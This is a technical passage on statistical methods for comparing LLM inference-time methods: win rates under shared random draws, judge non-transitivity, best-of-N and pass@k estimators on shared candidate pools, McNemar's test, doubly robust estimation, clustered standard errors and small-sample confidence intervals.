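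Suppose two copies of the same method each succeed half the time on every prompt. With independent draws, each copy has a strict win rate of 25%. If they succeed 90% of the time, the strict win rate is 9%, so it mostly reflects how unpredictable the copies are. With shared draws, the copies always tie, so the strict win rate is zero in both cases. Counting ties as half a win gives an expected win rate of 50% under either design. At a success rate of one half, the independent estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on 500 prompts, while the shared estimate is always exactly 50%.

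The comparison of identical copies is therefore strong evidence that shared draws help detect whether two systems differ, but weaker evidence that the shared-draw win rate measures how much better one system is. This is because two couplings can both give identical models identical answers and still produce different win rates for models that differ.

For pass-or-fail scores with half credit for ties, shared and independent random numbers estimate the same win rate, and positive covariance makes the shared estimate more precise. For graded chat answers, the independent win rate is better for deciding which method to deploy. The shared win rate is more useful for checking whether a small change, such as compressing the weights, has altered a model's behaviour.

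### Comparing methods through a baseline

The number of pairs grows quickly as methods are added, so many benchmarks compare each method with a single baseline, such as GPT-4-Turbo in AlpacaEval. Ranking methods by these win rates assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, A should beat B.

Even with a perfect judge, win rates against a baseline can rank two methods differently from a direct comparison. Suppose that, on one prompt, three methods each produce answers of three possible qualities with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three average 5. With independent draws, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. With A as the baseline, C therefore looks better than B, even though B beats C directly.

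Real judges add further inconsistencies. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Its preferences among three models were intransitive on 4% of the prompts when the models were clearly unequal and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on more than 20% of the prompts in every case. Rival inference-time methods often run on the same model, so comparisons between them are likely to resemble those between similar models.

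Averaging over prompts removed cycles among the 20 models tested, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If the win rates were transitive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. When Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. Some of these rank changes would occur even with a transitive judge, because nearly equal models can swap places by chance.

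The choice of baseline also affects how informative each verdict is. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested 22 models as baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using about 866,000 comparisons from five judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so the verdicts on those prompts couldn't be used to rank the other models. For an average pair of models, the two models' verdicts against the baseline differed on 45% of prompts when the baseline was o3 and on 61% when it was the mid-ranking o3 Mini.

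Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. They convert the results to ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)). When they adjusted for answer length, this method raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

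A tournament is practical for two or three inference-time methods. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that comparing three methods with each other takes no more verdicts than comparing all three with an outside baseline. Ordinary sampling is the natural baseline for testing whether each method improves on it, but the results shouldn't be used to rank the methods against each other. Having a judge score each answer separately would avoid baselines, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues caution that such scores may separate models less well and depend more on the choice of judge and prompt.

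### Reporting ties and coupling

The way researchers count ties can affect a win rate more than the difference between the methods does. Even and Josse list three conventions: counting a tie as a loss, counting it as half a win, or discarding it. The next table applies them to two hypothetical runs of the same comparison on 500 prompts. In both runs, method A has ten more wins than losses.

| Draws | Wins, ties and losses | Tie counts as a loss | Tie counts as half | Ties discarded |
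|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 130, 250 and 120 | 26.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Shared | 40, 430 and 30 | 8.0% | 51.0% | 57.1% |

The same shared-draw run can be reported as a win rate of 57.1% or 51.0%, depending on how ties are counted, and the first looks like a much larger advantage. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses for every pair, so that readers can calculate any of the three figures, and should say which convention the headline figure uses.

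Researchers who report win rates should also say whether the judge could declare a tie. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased both intransitivity and the judge's bias towards answers in a particular position. But forbidding ties isn't a good solution under coupling, because the judge would have to pick a winner even when the two texts are identical. A program can record identical texts as ties without calling the judge, and researchers should mention it if they use this method.

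A paper should report whether the methods shared random numbers and, if so, which sampling rule linked the draws. "Same seed" alone doesn't establish either. If the methods were compared through a baseline, the paper should also name the baseline and report whether every method was compared with the same stored baseline answers, and on what share of prompts the methods had different results against the baseline.

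## Comparing selection rules on a shared pool of candidates

A shared candidate pool is a single stored set of answers to each prompt, and the experimenter applies every selection rule to that set. For example, the experimenter might generate eight answers to each prompt, record each answer's score and whether it is correct, and then run best-of-8 and majority voting on the same eight. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a pool of 100 answers to each MATH500 question for every rule that picks from finished answers.

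Sampling a separate pool of candidates for each selection rule adds variance unrelated to the rules. Suppose a model solves a prompt 30% of the time and each rule picks from three candidates. A pool has no correct answer for a rule to pick 34% of the time. With separate pools, exactly one of two rules gets such a pool in 45% of comparisons, which cannot happen when they share a pool. Sharing usually raises the covariance C in the central equation, because both rules' results depend on the quality of the same candidates.

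When selection rules choose from a shared pool, a prompt affects the comparison only if the rules pick answers of different quality. Two rules often pick the same candidate, and when they don't, both picks may be right or both wrong. If all eight candidates are right, or all are wrong, every rule gets the same score on that prompt.

### The standard error from disagreements

For pass-or-fail answers, Wang's formula gives the variance of d, the difference between the rules on one prompt, from the shares of prompts on which only A or only B is right:

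Var(d) = q(A) + q(B) − (q(A) − q(B))²

The difference d is 1 in a share q(A) of cases, −1 in a share q(B), and 0 in the rest. Its average is therefore q(A) − q(B), and the average of its square is q(A) + q(B). The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives q(A) + q(B) − (q(A) − q(B))². On a shared pool, q(A) and q(B) both tend to be small, so the variance does too.

Suppose that, on 500 prompts, only rule A is right on 6% and only rule B is right on 4%. The gap is 2 points, the variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, and the standard error is √(0.0996 / 500), or 1.41 points. Two runs at about 70% accuracy, with separate prompts and separate candidates, would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 points. Each run would need roughly 2,100 prompts to match the shared pool's standard error. Running both rules on the same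 prompts but with separate candidates would give a standard error of about 2.0 points by Wang's p(1 − p) rule for single answers.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance to test whether compressing a model has damaged it. In the paper's typical case, the original and compressed models both score about 50% and differ on about 10% of questions. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of 2.2, so a real loss of quality could be mistaken for noise.

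### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts on which the two rules disagree. If the rules are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the chance that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact two-sided version, which calculates this chance from the binomial distribution. McNemar's original version approximates it by comparing (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution, where b and c are the numbers of disagreements that favour each rule.

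With 30 disagreements favouring A and 20 favouring B, McNemar's statistic is 10² / 50 = 2. The p-value is 0.16, or 0.20 with the exact test. The next table compares this case with the two at the start of the discussion of variance, where the methods also differed by ten prompts out of 500.

| Prompts only A got right | Prompts only B got right | Standard error of the gap | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
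| 11 | 1 | 0.7 points | 0.006 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 points | 0.20 |
| 105 | 95 | 2.8 points | 0.52 |

The same two-point gap is strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the last, so a paper that compares selection rules should report both disagreement counts. They take up no more space than the two accuracies.

Kübler and colleagues show that removing every question on which two models agree leaves the power of the test unchanged. They recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to separate the models, and cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions that did separate them. When the answers in a stored pool are already marked, an experimenter can identify the questions to drop without guessing. Prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong can't produce a disagreement, so there is no need to run an expensive scorer on them. They still count towards the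 500 prompts when calculating the gap in percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether compression has made a model worse. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00002 for a 0.79-point drop in a compressed Llama 3.1 8B model, measured over several datasets. When comparing two selection rules, a two-sided test is safer because either rule could be better.

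The test treats each prompt and its pool as one independent observation, so it accounts for random variation in both the candidates and the choice of prompts.

### Averaging best-of-N over every subset

A pool often contains more candidates than a rule needs. To evaluate best-of-3 on a pool of six, an experimenter could use the first three candidates, but that is only one of 20 possible groups of three. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, give a formula that averages over all of them without listing them:

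1. Sort the M candidates in the pool from lowest to highest score.
2. The candidate in position i wins a group of N if the group contains it and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it.
3. Write choose(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things from a. The candidate then wins choose(i − 1, N − 1) of the choose(M, N) groups.

The estimate for the prompt is

Σᵢ [choose(i − 1, N − 1) / choose(M, N)] × quality of candidate i

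The estimate is unbiased because every group of N is a fair sample of N independent answers. Suppose the correctness of six candidates, from lowest to highest score, is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Position by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Groups of three it wins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Correct candidates win 3 + 6 = 9 of the 20 groups, so the estimated accuracy of best-of-3 is 0.45. Taking the top candidate in the pool gives 0, but that estimates the accuracy of best-of-6.

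Tied scores are common when a judge gives whole-number grades, and a program that only sorts the list would favour whichever tied candidate was stored later. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights of tied candidates, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the top two candidates above had the same score, each would win (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 groups, and the estimate would rise to 0.55.

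A result in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) can be used to check the code. If each candidate's quality is replaced by its position divided by M + 1, the formula should give exactly N / (N + 1) for any pool without ties. For the pool of six and N = 3, it gives 0.75.

To keep evaluation separate from selection, Nakano and colleagues rated the winners with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well for N up to 64. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which tests reward models for questions about images, uses the reward model being tested to rank 64 stored answers per question and GPT-4o to grade the winners.

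We can also use the same groups to evaluate majority voting. Suppose the three correct candidates give the same answer and the three wrong ones all differ. Ten of the 20 groups contain at least two correct candidates, so the vote succeeds. Nine contain one correct candidate and two wrong ones, which is a three-way tie, so a random tie-break succeeds a third of the time. The estimate for a vote of three is (10 + 9/3) / 20 = 0.65, which is 0.20 higher than the best-of-3 estimate on this prompt. For larger pools, a random sample of groups is enough, as long as both rules are evaluated on the same sample.

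The difference on a prompt can now be a fraction, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to these averages, and the experimenter needs the standard error of the per-prompt differences instead. Like repeats, candidates and groups from one pool don't count as separate prompts. Shah and Li therefore advise that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data, should redraw whole prompts with their pools.

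### The pass@k formula

A rule that always picks a correct candidate when there is one shows how much a better scorer could gain. Its success rate with k candidates is called pass@k, and programming tests use it widely because unit tests can act as the perfect checker. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from a pool of M answers, of which c are correct:

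pass@k = 1 − choose(M − c, k) / choose(M, k)

The fraction is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. The formula gives the subset average for a scorer that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In the pool of six, three answers are correct (c = 3), and only one of the 20 groups of three is entirely wrong, so pass@3 is 0.95. Best-of-3 with the actual scorer averaged 0.45, so the scorer's ranking errors reduce the result on this prompt by 0.50.

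Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Their results on HumanEval depended heavily on how an answer was selected. One of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with a single answer. With 100 answers per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%.

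### One pool, many values of N

A single pool can provide estimates for every N up to its size. A prefix sweep does this by applying the selection rule to the first N stored candidates for each N. The next table compares the prefix sweep with the subset average, assuming the model generated the six candidates, numbered by score rank, in the order 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 3.

| N | Prefix sweep | Subset average | Perfect checker (pass@N) |
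|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The prefix sweep is also unbiased, but it depends on the order in which the answers arrived. Averaging it over all 720 orders would give exactly the subset average, so the subset average never has a higher variance than the prefix sweep, and it requires no extra answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) uses the subset average because drawing fresh answers for every N would waste the ones already generated.

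Estimates for different N are correlated because they use the same candidates. In the table, the top-ranked candidate is wrong, which lowers the subset average at N = 4, 5 and 6. Averaging over many prompts produces a curve that is smooth because its points share data, not because the estimates are precise. The whole curve can still be too high or too low, and a peak at N = 16 may come from a few pools.

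The correlation makes a comparison between two values of N more precise, because the sampling noise shared by both estimates partly cancels in the per-prompt differences (here, 0.450 − 0.533 = −0.083 for N = 3 minus N = 2).

### When N approaches the pool size

The top candidate in a pool is selected in N/M of the groups, so the estimate for each prompt depends on fewer candidates as N approaches M. In a pool of 512, the effective number of candidates (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) is about 120 for best-of-8 but only 3 for best-of-256. At N = M there is a single group, and the estimate comes from one run of the rule.

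Cheng and colleagues' ranking results are of this last kind, since the top answer of a pool of 100 is one run of best-of-100. They compared versions of a scorer that has the model judge its own answer. Some versions insert filler text, such as a countdown from 50 to 1, before the verdict. On the harder questions, the versions differed by about nine points in how often the base model's top-ranked answer was correct. Luckier candidates can't explain that gap, because every version ranked the same answers. But each version made only one pick per question, so the size of the gap could change with a second set of pools.

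Drawing the groups with replacement introduces bias, because the same candidate can appear twice, leaving a group of three with at most two distinct candidates. Suppose a model is right half the time, so that its true pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Estimating the success rate from six answers and putting it into the same formula gives 0.8125 on average. The underestimate shrinks as the pool grows, so a method with a larger pool can look better for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't entirely disappear even when the pool is more than five times as large as k. With an imperfect scorer, the error can go in either direction. In the pool of six, best-of-3 has an accuracy of 0.486 when sampling with replacement, compared with 0.45 without replacement.

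Some bias may be worth accepting. Researchers who tune a model's training settings also want to know the expected best result of n attempts, and Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the usual estimate, which samples with replacement, is too low. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, then found that the unbiased alternative had the highest variance of three estimators, by a margin that grew with n. They also simulated choosing between two text classifiers, with 15 to 30 attempts each and n equal to the number of attempts, and chose the worse classifier more often with the unbiased estimator than with the biased ones. Dodge and colleagues recommend sampling with replacement.

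That result applies when n is as large as the pool and running more attempts is impractical. With 100 attempts, all three estimators gave very similar curves. Generating extra answers from a language model usually takes far less compute than extra training runs, so the better solution for best-of-N is to draw a pool several times larger than the largest N of interest and use the unbiased formula.

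### Luck that a shared pool does not remove

A shared pool cancels only the sampling luck that affects both rules. Suppose that, on a certain kind of prompt, the majority vote is always right, but 5% of the model's answers are wrong and get a very high score from the reward model. A pool of eight contains at least one such answer 34% of the time, and best-of-8 then fails. The vote's true advantage on these prompts is therefore 34 percentage points, but an estimate from 20 prompts with one pool each has a standard error of 11 points and could easily come out as 20 or 50. Using more prompts or more pools per prompt reduces this noise, which the standard error of the per-prompt differences already includes.

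The scorer can also add randomness if it is a language model that gives the same answer different scores each time. Suppose eight candidates are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be 1.4 points above the true quality on average. Using that score to evaluate the winner makes best-of-8 look better than a single answer when it isn't.

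Shah and Li's solution is to score each candidate several times and use different scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores per candidate, the experimenter picks the winner with the first two and evaluates it with the third, then rotates the roles and averages the three results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a rule that selects with two scores. They prove that no formula can give an unbiased estimate for a rule that selects with all three, unless the experimenter scores the winner once more. The correction removes only the bias caused by noise in the scores, so the estimate will still be too high if the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of answer.

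### Why one decoding method's pool cannot test another

A stored pool represents only the decoding method that generated it, so Cheng and colleagues used one pool for all their selection rules but had to generate new ones for two methods that use scores during generation. Sequential Monte Carlo extends 100 partial answers in parallel and regularly replaces some with copies of the high-scoring ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. The table gives their results for the base model, with the model's judgement of its own answers as the score.

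| How the pool was generated | Accuracy of a single answer | Distinct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 48.8% | 97.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 33.7% | 13.3 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 55.2% | 100.0 |

A majority vote over 13 distinct texts and their copies is very different from a vote over 98 distinct texts, so results from the ordinary pool wouldn't predict its outcome. Cheng and colleagues also warn that sequential Monte Carlo produces answers related through copying, whereas the pass@k formula assumes independent answers. They leave out methods that change the probability of each token, such as reward-guided decoding, because those methods don't rerank finished answers.

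An experimenter could in principle reweight stored answers by how much more probable each one is under the new method, but a handful of answers would dominate the estimate because the per-token probability ratios multiply over the length of the text. If the new method makes every token 1% more probable, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000.

To compare two decoding methods that both end in best-of-N, the experimenter needs a separate pool for each. Mixing their candidates in one pool doesn't help because, as Shah and Li point out, a pool with four answers from each of two generators differs from a pool with eight answers from one. Shared random numbers can link the two pools, and the selection rules can still share candidates within each pool.

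### When only one answer per prompt has a known result

The subset formula requires knowing the quality of every candidate. On a mathematics test, a program can check them all, but a company may have user ratings only for the one answer each user saw. Schweisthal and colleagues developed a method for estimating best-of-N performance from such data. It requires a scorer and additional unrated answers to each prompt, but not the model's token probabilities.

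The first step is to calculate a weight for the rated answer, which is how many times more often best-of-N would return it than the model would on its own. Let F be the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score no higher than the rated one, and let F⁻ be the share that score strictly lower. The weight is

w = (Fᴺ − F⁻ᴺ) / (F − F⁻)

When any particular answer is rare, this is close to N × Fᴺ⁻¹, which depends only on the answer's rank.

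| Share of answers that score lower | Weight for N = 8 | Weight for N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 198 |

Inserting an estimated share into this formula would bias the weight, for the same reason that sampling with replacement does. Schweisthal and colleagues instead count groups of N − 1 unrated answers. If L of M unrated answers score below the rated one and there are no ties, the unbiased weight is N × choose(L, N − 1) / choose(M, N − 1).

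They compare three estimators. Weighting multiplies each known result by its weight and averages over prompts. It is unbiased but noisy. The plug-in estimator trains a model to predict results, applies it to the best-of-N winners among the stored answers, and averages the predictions. It has little noise, but any error in the predictions carries over. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

predicted result of the best-of-N winner + w × (actual result of the rated answer − its predicted result)

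Suppose the prediction for the best-of-8 winner is 0.80, and the rated answer has a weight of 3.8 and a predicted 0.70 chance of being correct. If the rated answer is correct, the prompt contributes 0.80 + 3.8 × 0.30 = 1.94. If it is wrong, the prompt contributes 0.80 − 3.8 × 0.70 = −1.86. When the prediction of 0.70 is accurate, the contributions average 0.80. When it is too high, wrong answers occur more often than predicted and lower the average by the right amount. The estimator is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise.

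Schweisthal and colleagues first tested the estimators on simulated data with 4,096 rated answers, where they could calculate the true value exactly. Both the scorer and the predictions overrated some rare, bad answers. The table gives the average width of the 95% confidence intervals and how often they contained the true value over 300 repetitions. Results are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| N | Estimator | Bias | Interval width | Coverage |
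|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighting | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighting | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At N = 8, the doubly robust intervals are about half as wide as those from weighting and equally reliable. At N = 256 they are wider, because the predictions are worst on the answers that best-of-256 selects. An interval 0.455 wide covers nearly half the scale, so it would rarely help anyone choose between two methods.

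The second test used GSM8K, with 512 stored answers to each of 3,973 prompts, three language models and two reward models as scorers. In each of 500 repetitions, the researchers revealed whether one randomly chosen answer per prompt was correct and treated the other 511 as unrated. At N = 256, the doubly robust intervals were 13 to 36 percentage points wide, compared with 63 to 74 for weighting. But they contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for the weighting intervals and 0% for the plug-in intervals. The plug-in estimates were still closer to the truth on average than the doubly robust ones in all six combinations of model and scorer, because their bias was smaller than the doubly robust estimator's noise.

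The poor precision at large N comes from the weights, which at N = 256 fall almost entirely on prompts whose one rated answer happened to rank near the top. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. If the researchers had used the correctness of all 512 answers, the subset formula would have given an interval at most 3.1 points wide. The doubly robust estimator is useful when ratings are scarce, but checking every stored answer is better when that is possible.

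### Choosing N from the same data

More candidates don't always improve the result, so Schweisthal and colleagues also used their estimates to choose N among the powers of two from 1 to 256. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy tends to favor values whose estimates are high by luck, and the estimates for large N are the noisiest.

Their alternative calculates a lower bound on each N's gain over a single answer. The bounds are simultaneous, so all of them should hold at once in 95% of experiments. To calculate the bounds, the researchers multiply each prompt's deviation from the average gain by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, using the same number for that prompt at every N to preserve the correlation between the estimates. They then record the largest standardised error across all values of N. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how large that error gets by chance,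 and the 95th percentile sets the margin for every bound. The rule picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

The next table gives the results with the doubly robust estimator over 100 repetitions, measured on GSM8K's separate test set. Gains are in percentage points over a single answer. Harm is the share of repetitions in which the chosen N was worse than a single answer.

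| Model and scorer | Gain with N fixed at 256 | Highest estimate: gain and harm | Highest lower bound: gain and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Skywork | 23.71 | 22.91, 0% | 20.57, 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 15.92 | 15.07, 0% | 14.12, 0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.91, 0% | 2.23, 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, OASST | 4.23 | 4.51, 0% | 3.98, 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09, 53% | −0.05, 12% |
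| Qwen3.5 4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82, 73% | −0.19, 14% |

With the stronger Skywork scorer, more candidates always helped, and the more cautious lower-bound rule lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points. With the weaker OASST scorer, the lower bound prevented most of the harmful choices for Llama and Qwen. For Qwen with this scorer, a single answer was the best option, so the highest-estimate rule could not improve on it and did worse in 73 of 100 repetitions.

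Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule causes harm in at most about 5% of experiments, but only when enough prompts are rated. The observed rates of 12% and 14% are higher because the doubly robust intervals are too narrow at large N. Also allowing N = 512, the entire pool, raised the rates to 24% and 33%. Weighting instead of the doubly robust estimator kept the harm rate at or below 1% in every case but captured less of the available gain. For Qwen with the Skywork scorer, it gained only 0.38 of the possible 3.11 points.

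## Significance tests, sample size and picking the best of many results

A significance test starts from the assumption that two methods are equally good, so that the true difference Δ is zero. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the observed one. With enough prompts, the observed difference D follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around Δ, and the calculation needs only one ratio:

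z = D / standard error of D

When Δ is zero, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of experiments. Researchers conventionally call a z outside this range significant at the 5% level. This test is equivalent to checking whether the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

Much of the later work on language models starts from Miller, who illustrates the test with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on MATH, 3.1 points lower on HumanEval and 2.7 points lower on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages. Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, but the paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so only Galleon's lead on MATH is significant. The MGSM difference would also have counted as significant (z = −2.1) if the analysis had treated all 2,500 questions as unrelated and combined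 the two models' separate standard errors of 0.9 points.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores. If two models are equally accurate, pairing their scores by question reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to the correlation, so a paired analysis needs 30% to 70% fewer questions than an unpaired one for the same precision.

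The right standard error also depends on whether the claim covers a fixed list of questions or a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls accuracy on the fixed list benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy. Some of the 22 language models NIST analysed differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for every question and an ability for every language model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but required further assumptions about the data.

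### Prompts that share a source

When several questions concern the same passage, Miller calculates the standard error of a paired difference by adding up the deviations within each group, or cluster, before squaring:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (dᵢ − D))² ]

Here dᵢ is the difference between the methods on question i. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all five questions about each passage always have the same difference, the standard error is √5 (about 2.2) times the ordinary one.

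For clusters of m questions, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions from the same cluster. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of clustering on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school problem from a template. Every draw contained 100 problems, but the number of templates varied.

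| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. In the extreme case of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a single code repository, resampling repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score.

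Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.24. Such estimates can often be made from public results. On SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

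These figures describe one model's score. In a paired difference, ρ is the correlation between differences on questions from the same source, which can be much smaller because the same sources are hard for both methods. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro and found a median correlation of 0.001 within subjects, but each subject has about 859 questions, so even that nearly doubles the variance. For one pair, a 6.6-point gap came mainly from a few subjects. Accounting for the correlation within subjects raised the number of questions needed to detect that gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the test.

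Whether that correction is appropriate depends on what varies from test to test. Treating subjects as clusters assumes that another test would cover a different random selection of subjects. In Qiu's experiment on MATH500, grouping problems by subject and difficulty predicted the noise well when each draw included only 12 of the 35 groups, but the excess noise disappeared when every draw had the same mix of groups. Shared passages and templates should therefore count as clusters, but subjects should count only if the conclusion extends to subjects outside the test.

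### What to resample in a bootstrap

For a paired comparison, the bootstrap procedure is:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep the scores of both methods and average all their repeats.
3. Calculate the difference D on this new set of prompts.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results, or use the middle 95% as a confidence interval.

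If prompts share passages or templates, the first step should draw whole clusters of related prompts. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives the same answer, but it is convenient for more complicated measures.

Many papers instead calculate an error bar from the spread of a method's overall score across seeds. Every seed uses the same prompts, so this error bar omits prompt noise. The next table compares the two error bars for a difference between methods, with a prompt variance P of 0.02 and a generation variance of 0.10 for each method, on 500 prompts with independent draws.

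| Repeats | Standard error from seeds alone | Standard error including prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 points | 2.10 points |
| 10 | 0.63 points | 0.89 points |
| 100 | 0.20 points | 0.66 points |

With more repeats, the first column approaches zero, but the second never falls below 0.63 points. With 100 repeats, the seed-based error bar is correct only for a claim about those 500 prompts, and is less than a third of the correct size for a claim about new prompts.

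Redrawing both the prompts and the repeats within each prompt makes the standard error too large. The averages in step 2 already contain generation noise, so redrawing the repeats counts most of it twice. In the example with ten repeats, the standard error would be 1.08 points rather than 0.89.

### When a test is too small for the normal curve

The central limit theorem guarantees that averages of many independent scores follow a normal curve, but doesn't specify how many scores are enough. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) investigated this by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 tests of each size per accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less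 often with fewer. The bootstrap also failed, because it resamples the observed results, and a small set of results has too little variety.

Perfect scores and scores of zero account for much of the problem. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated variance is zero and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every number of correct answers is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(N + 1) of tests with N questions have a perfect score or a score of zero, which is 18% with 10 questions and 2% with 100. The normal interval misses the true accuracy in all those cases, which explains most of the shortfall at 100 questions. Methods with middling accuracy are less likely to get such scores.

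Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. The first is the Wilson interval, a standard correction, which gives 84% to 100% for a perfect score on 20 questions. The second is Bayesian. It treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updates on the data to give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). For the same perfect score, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

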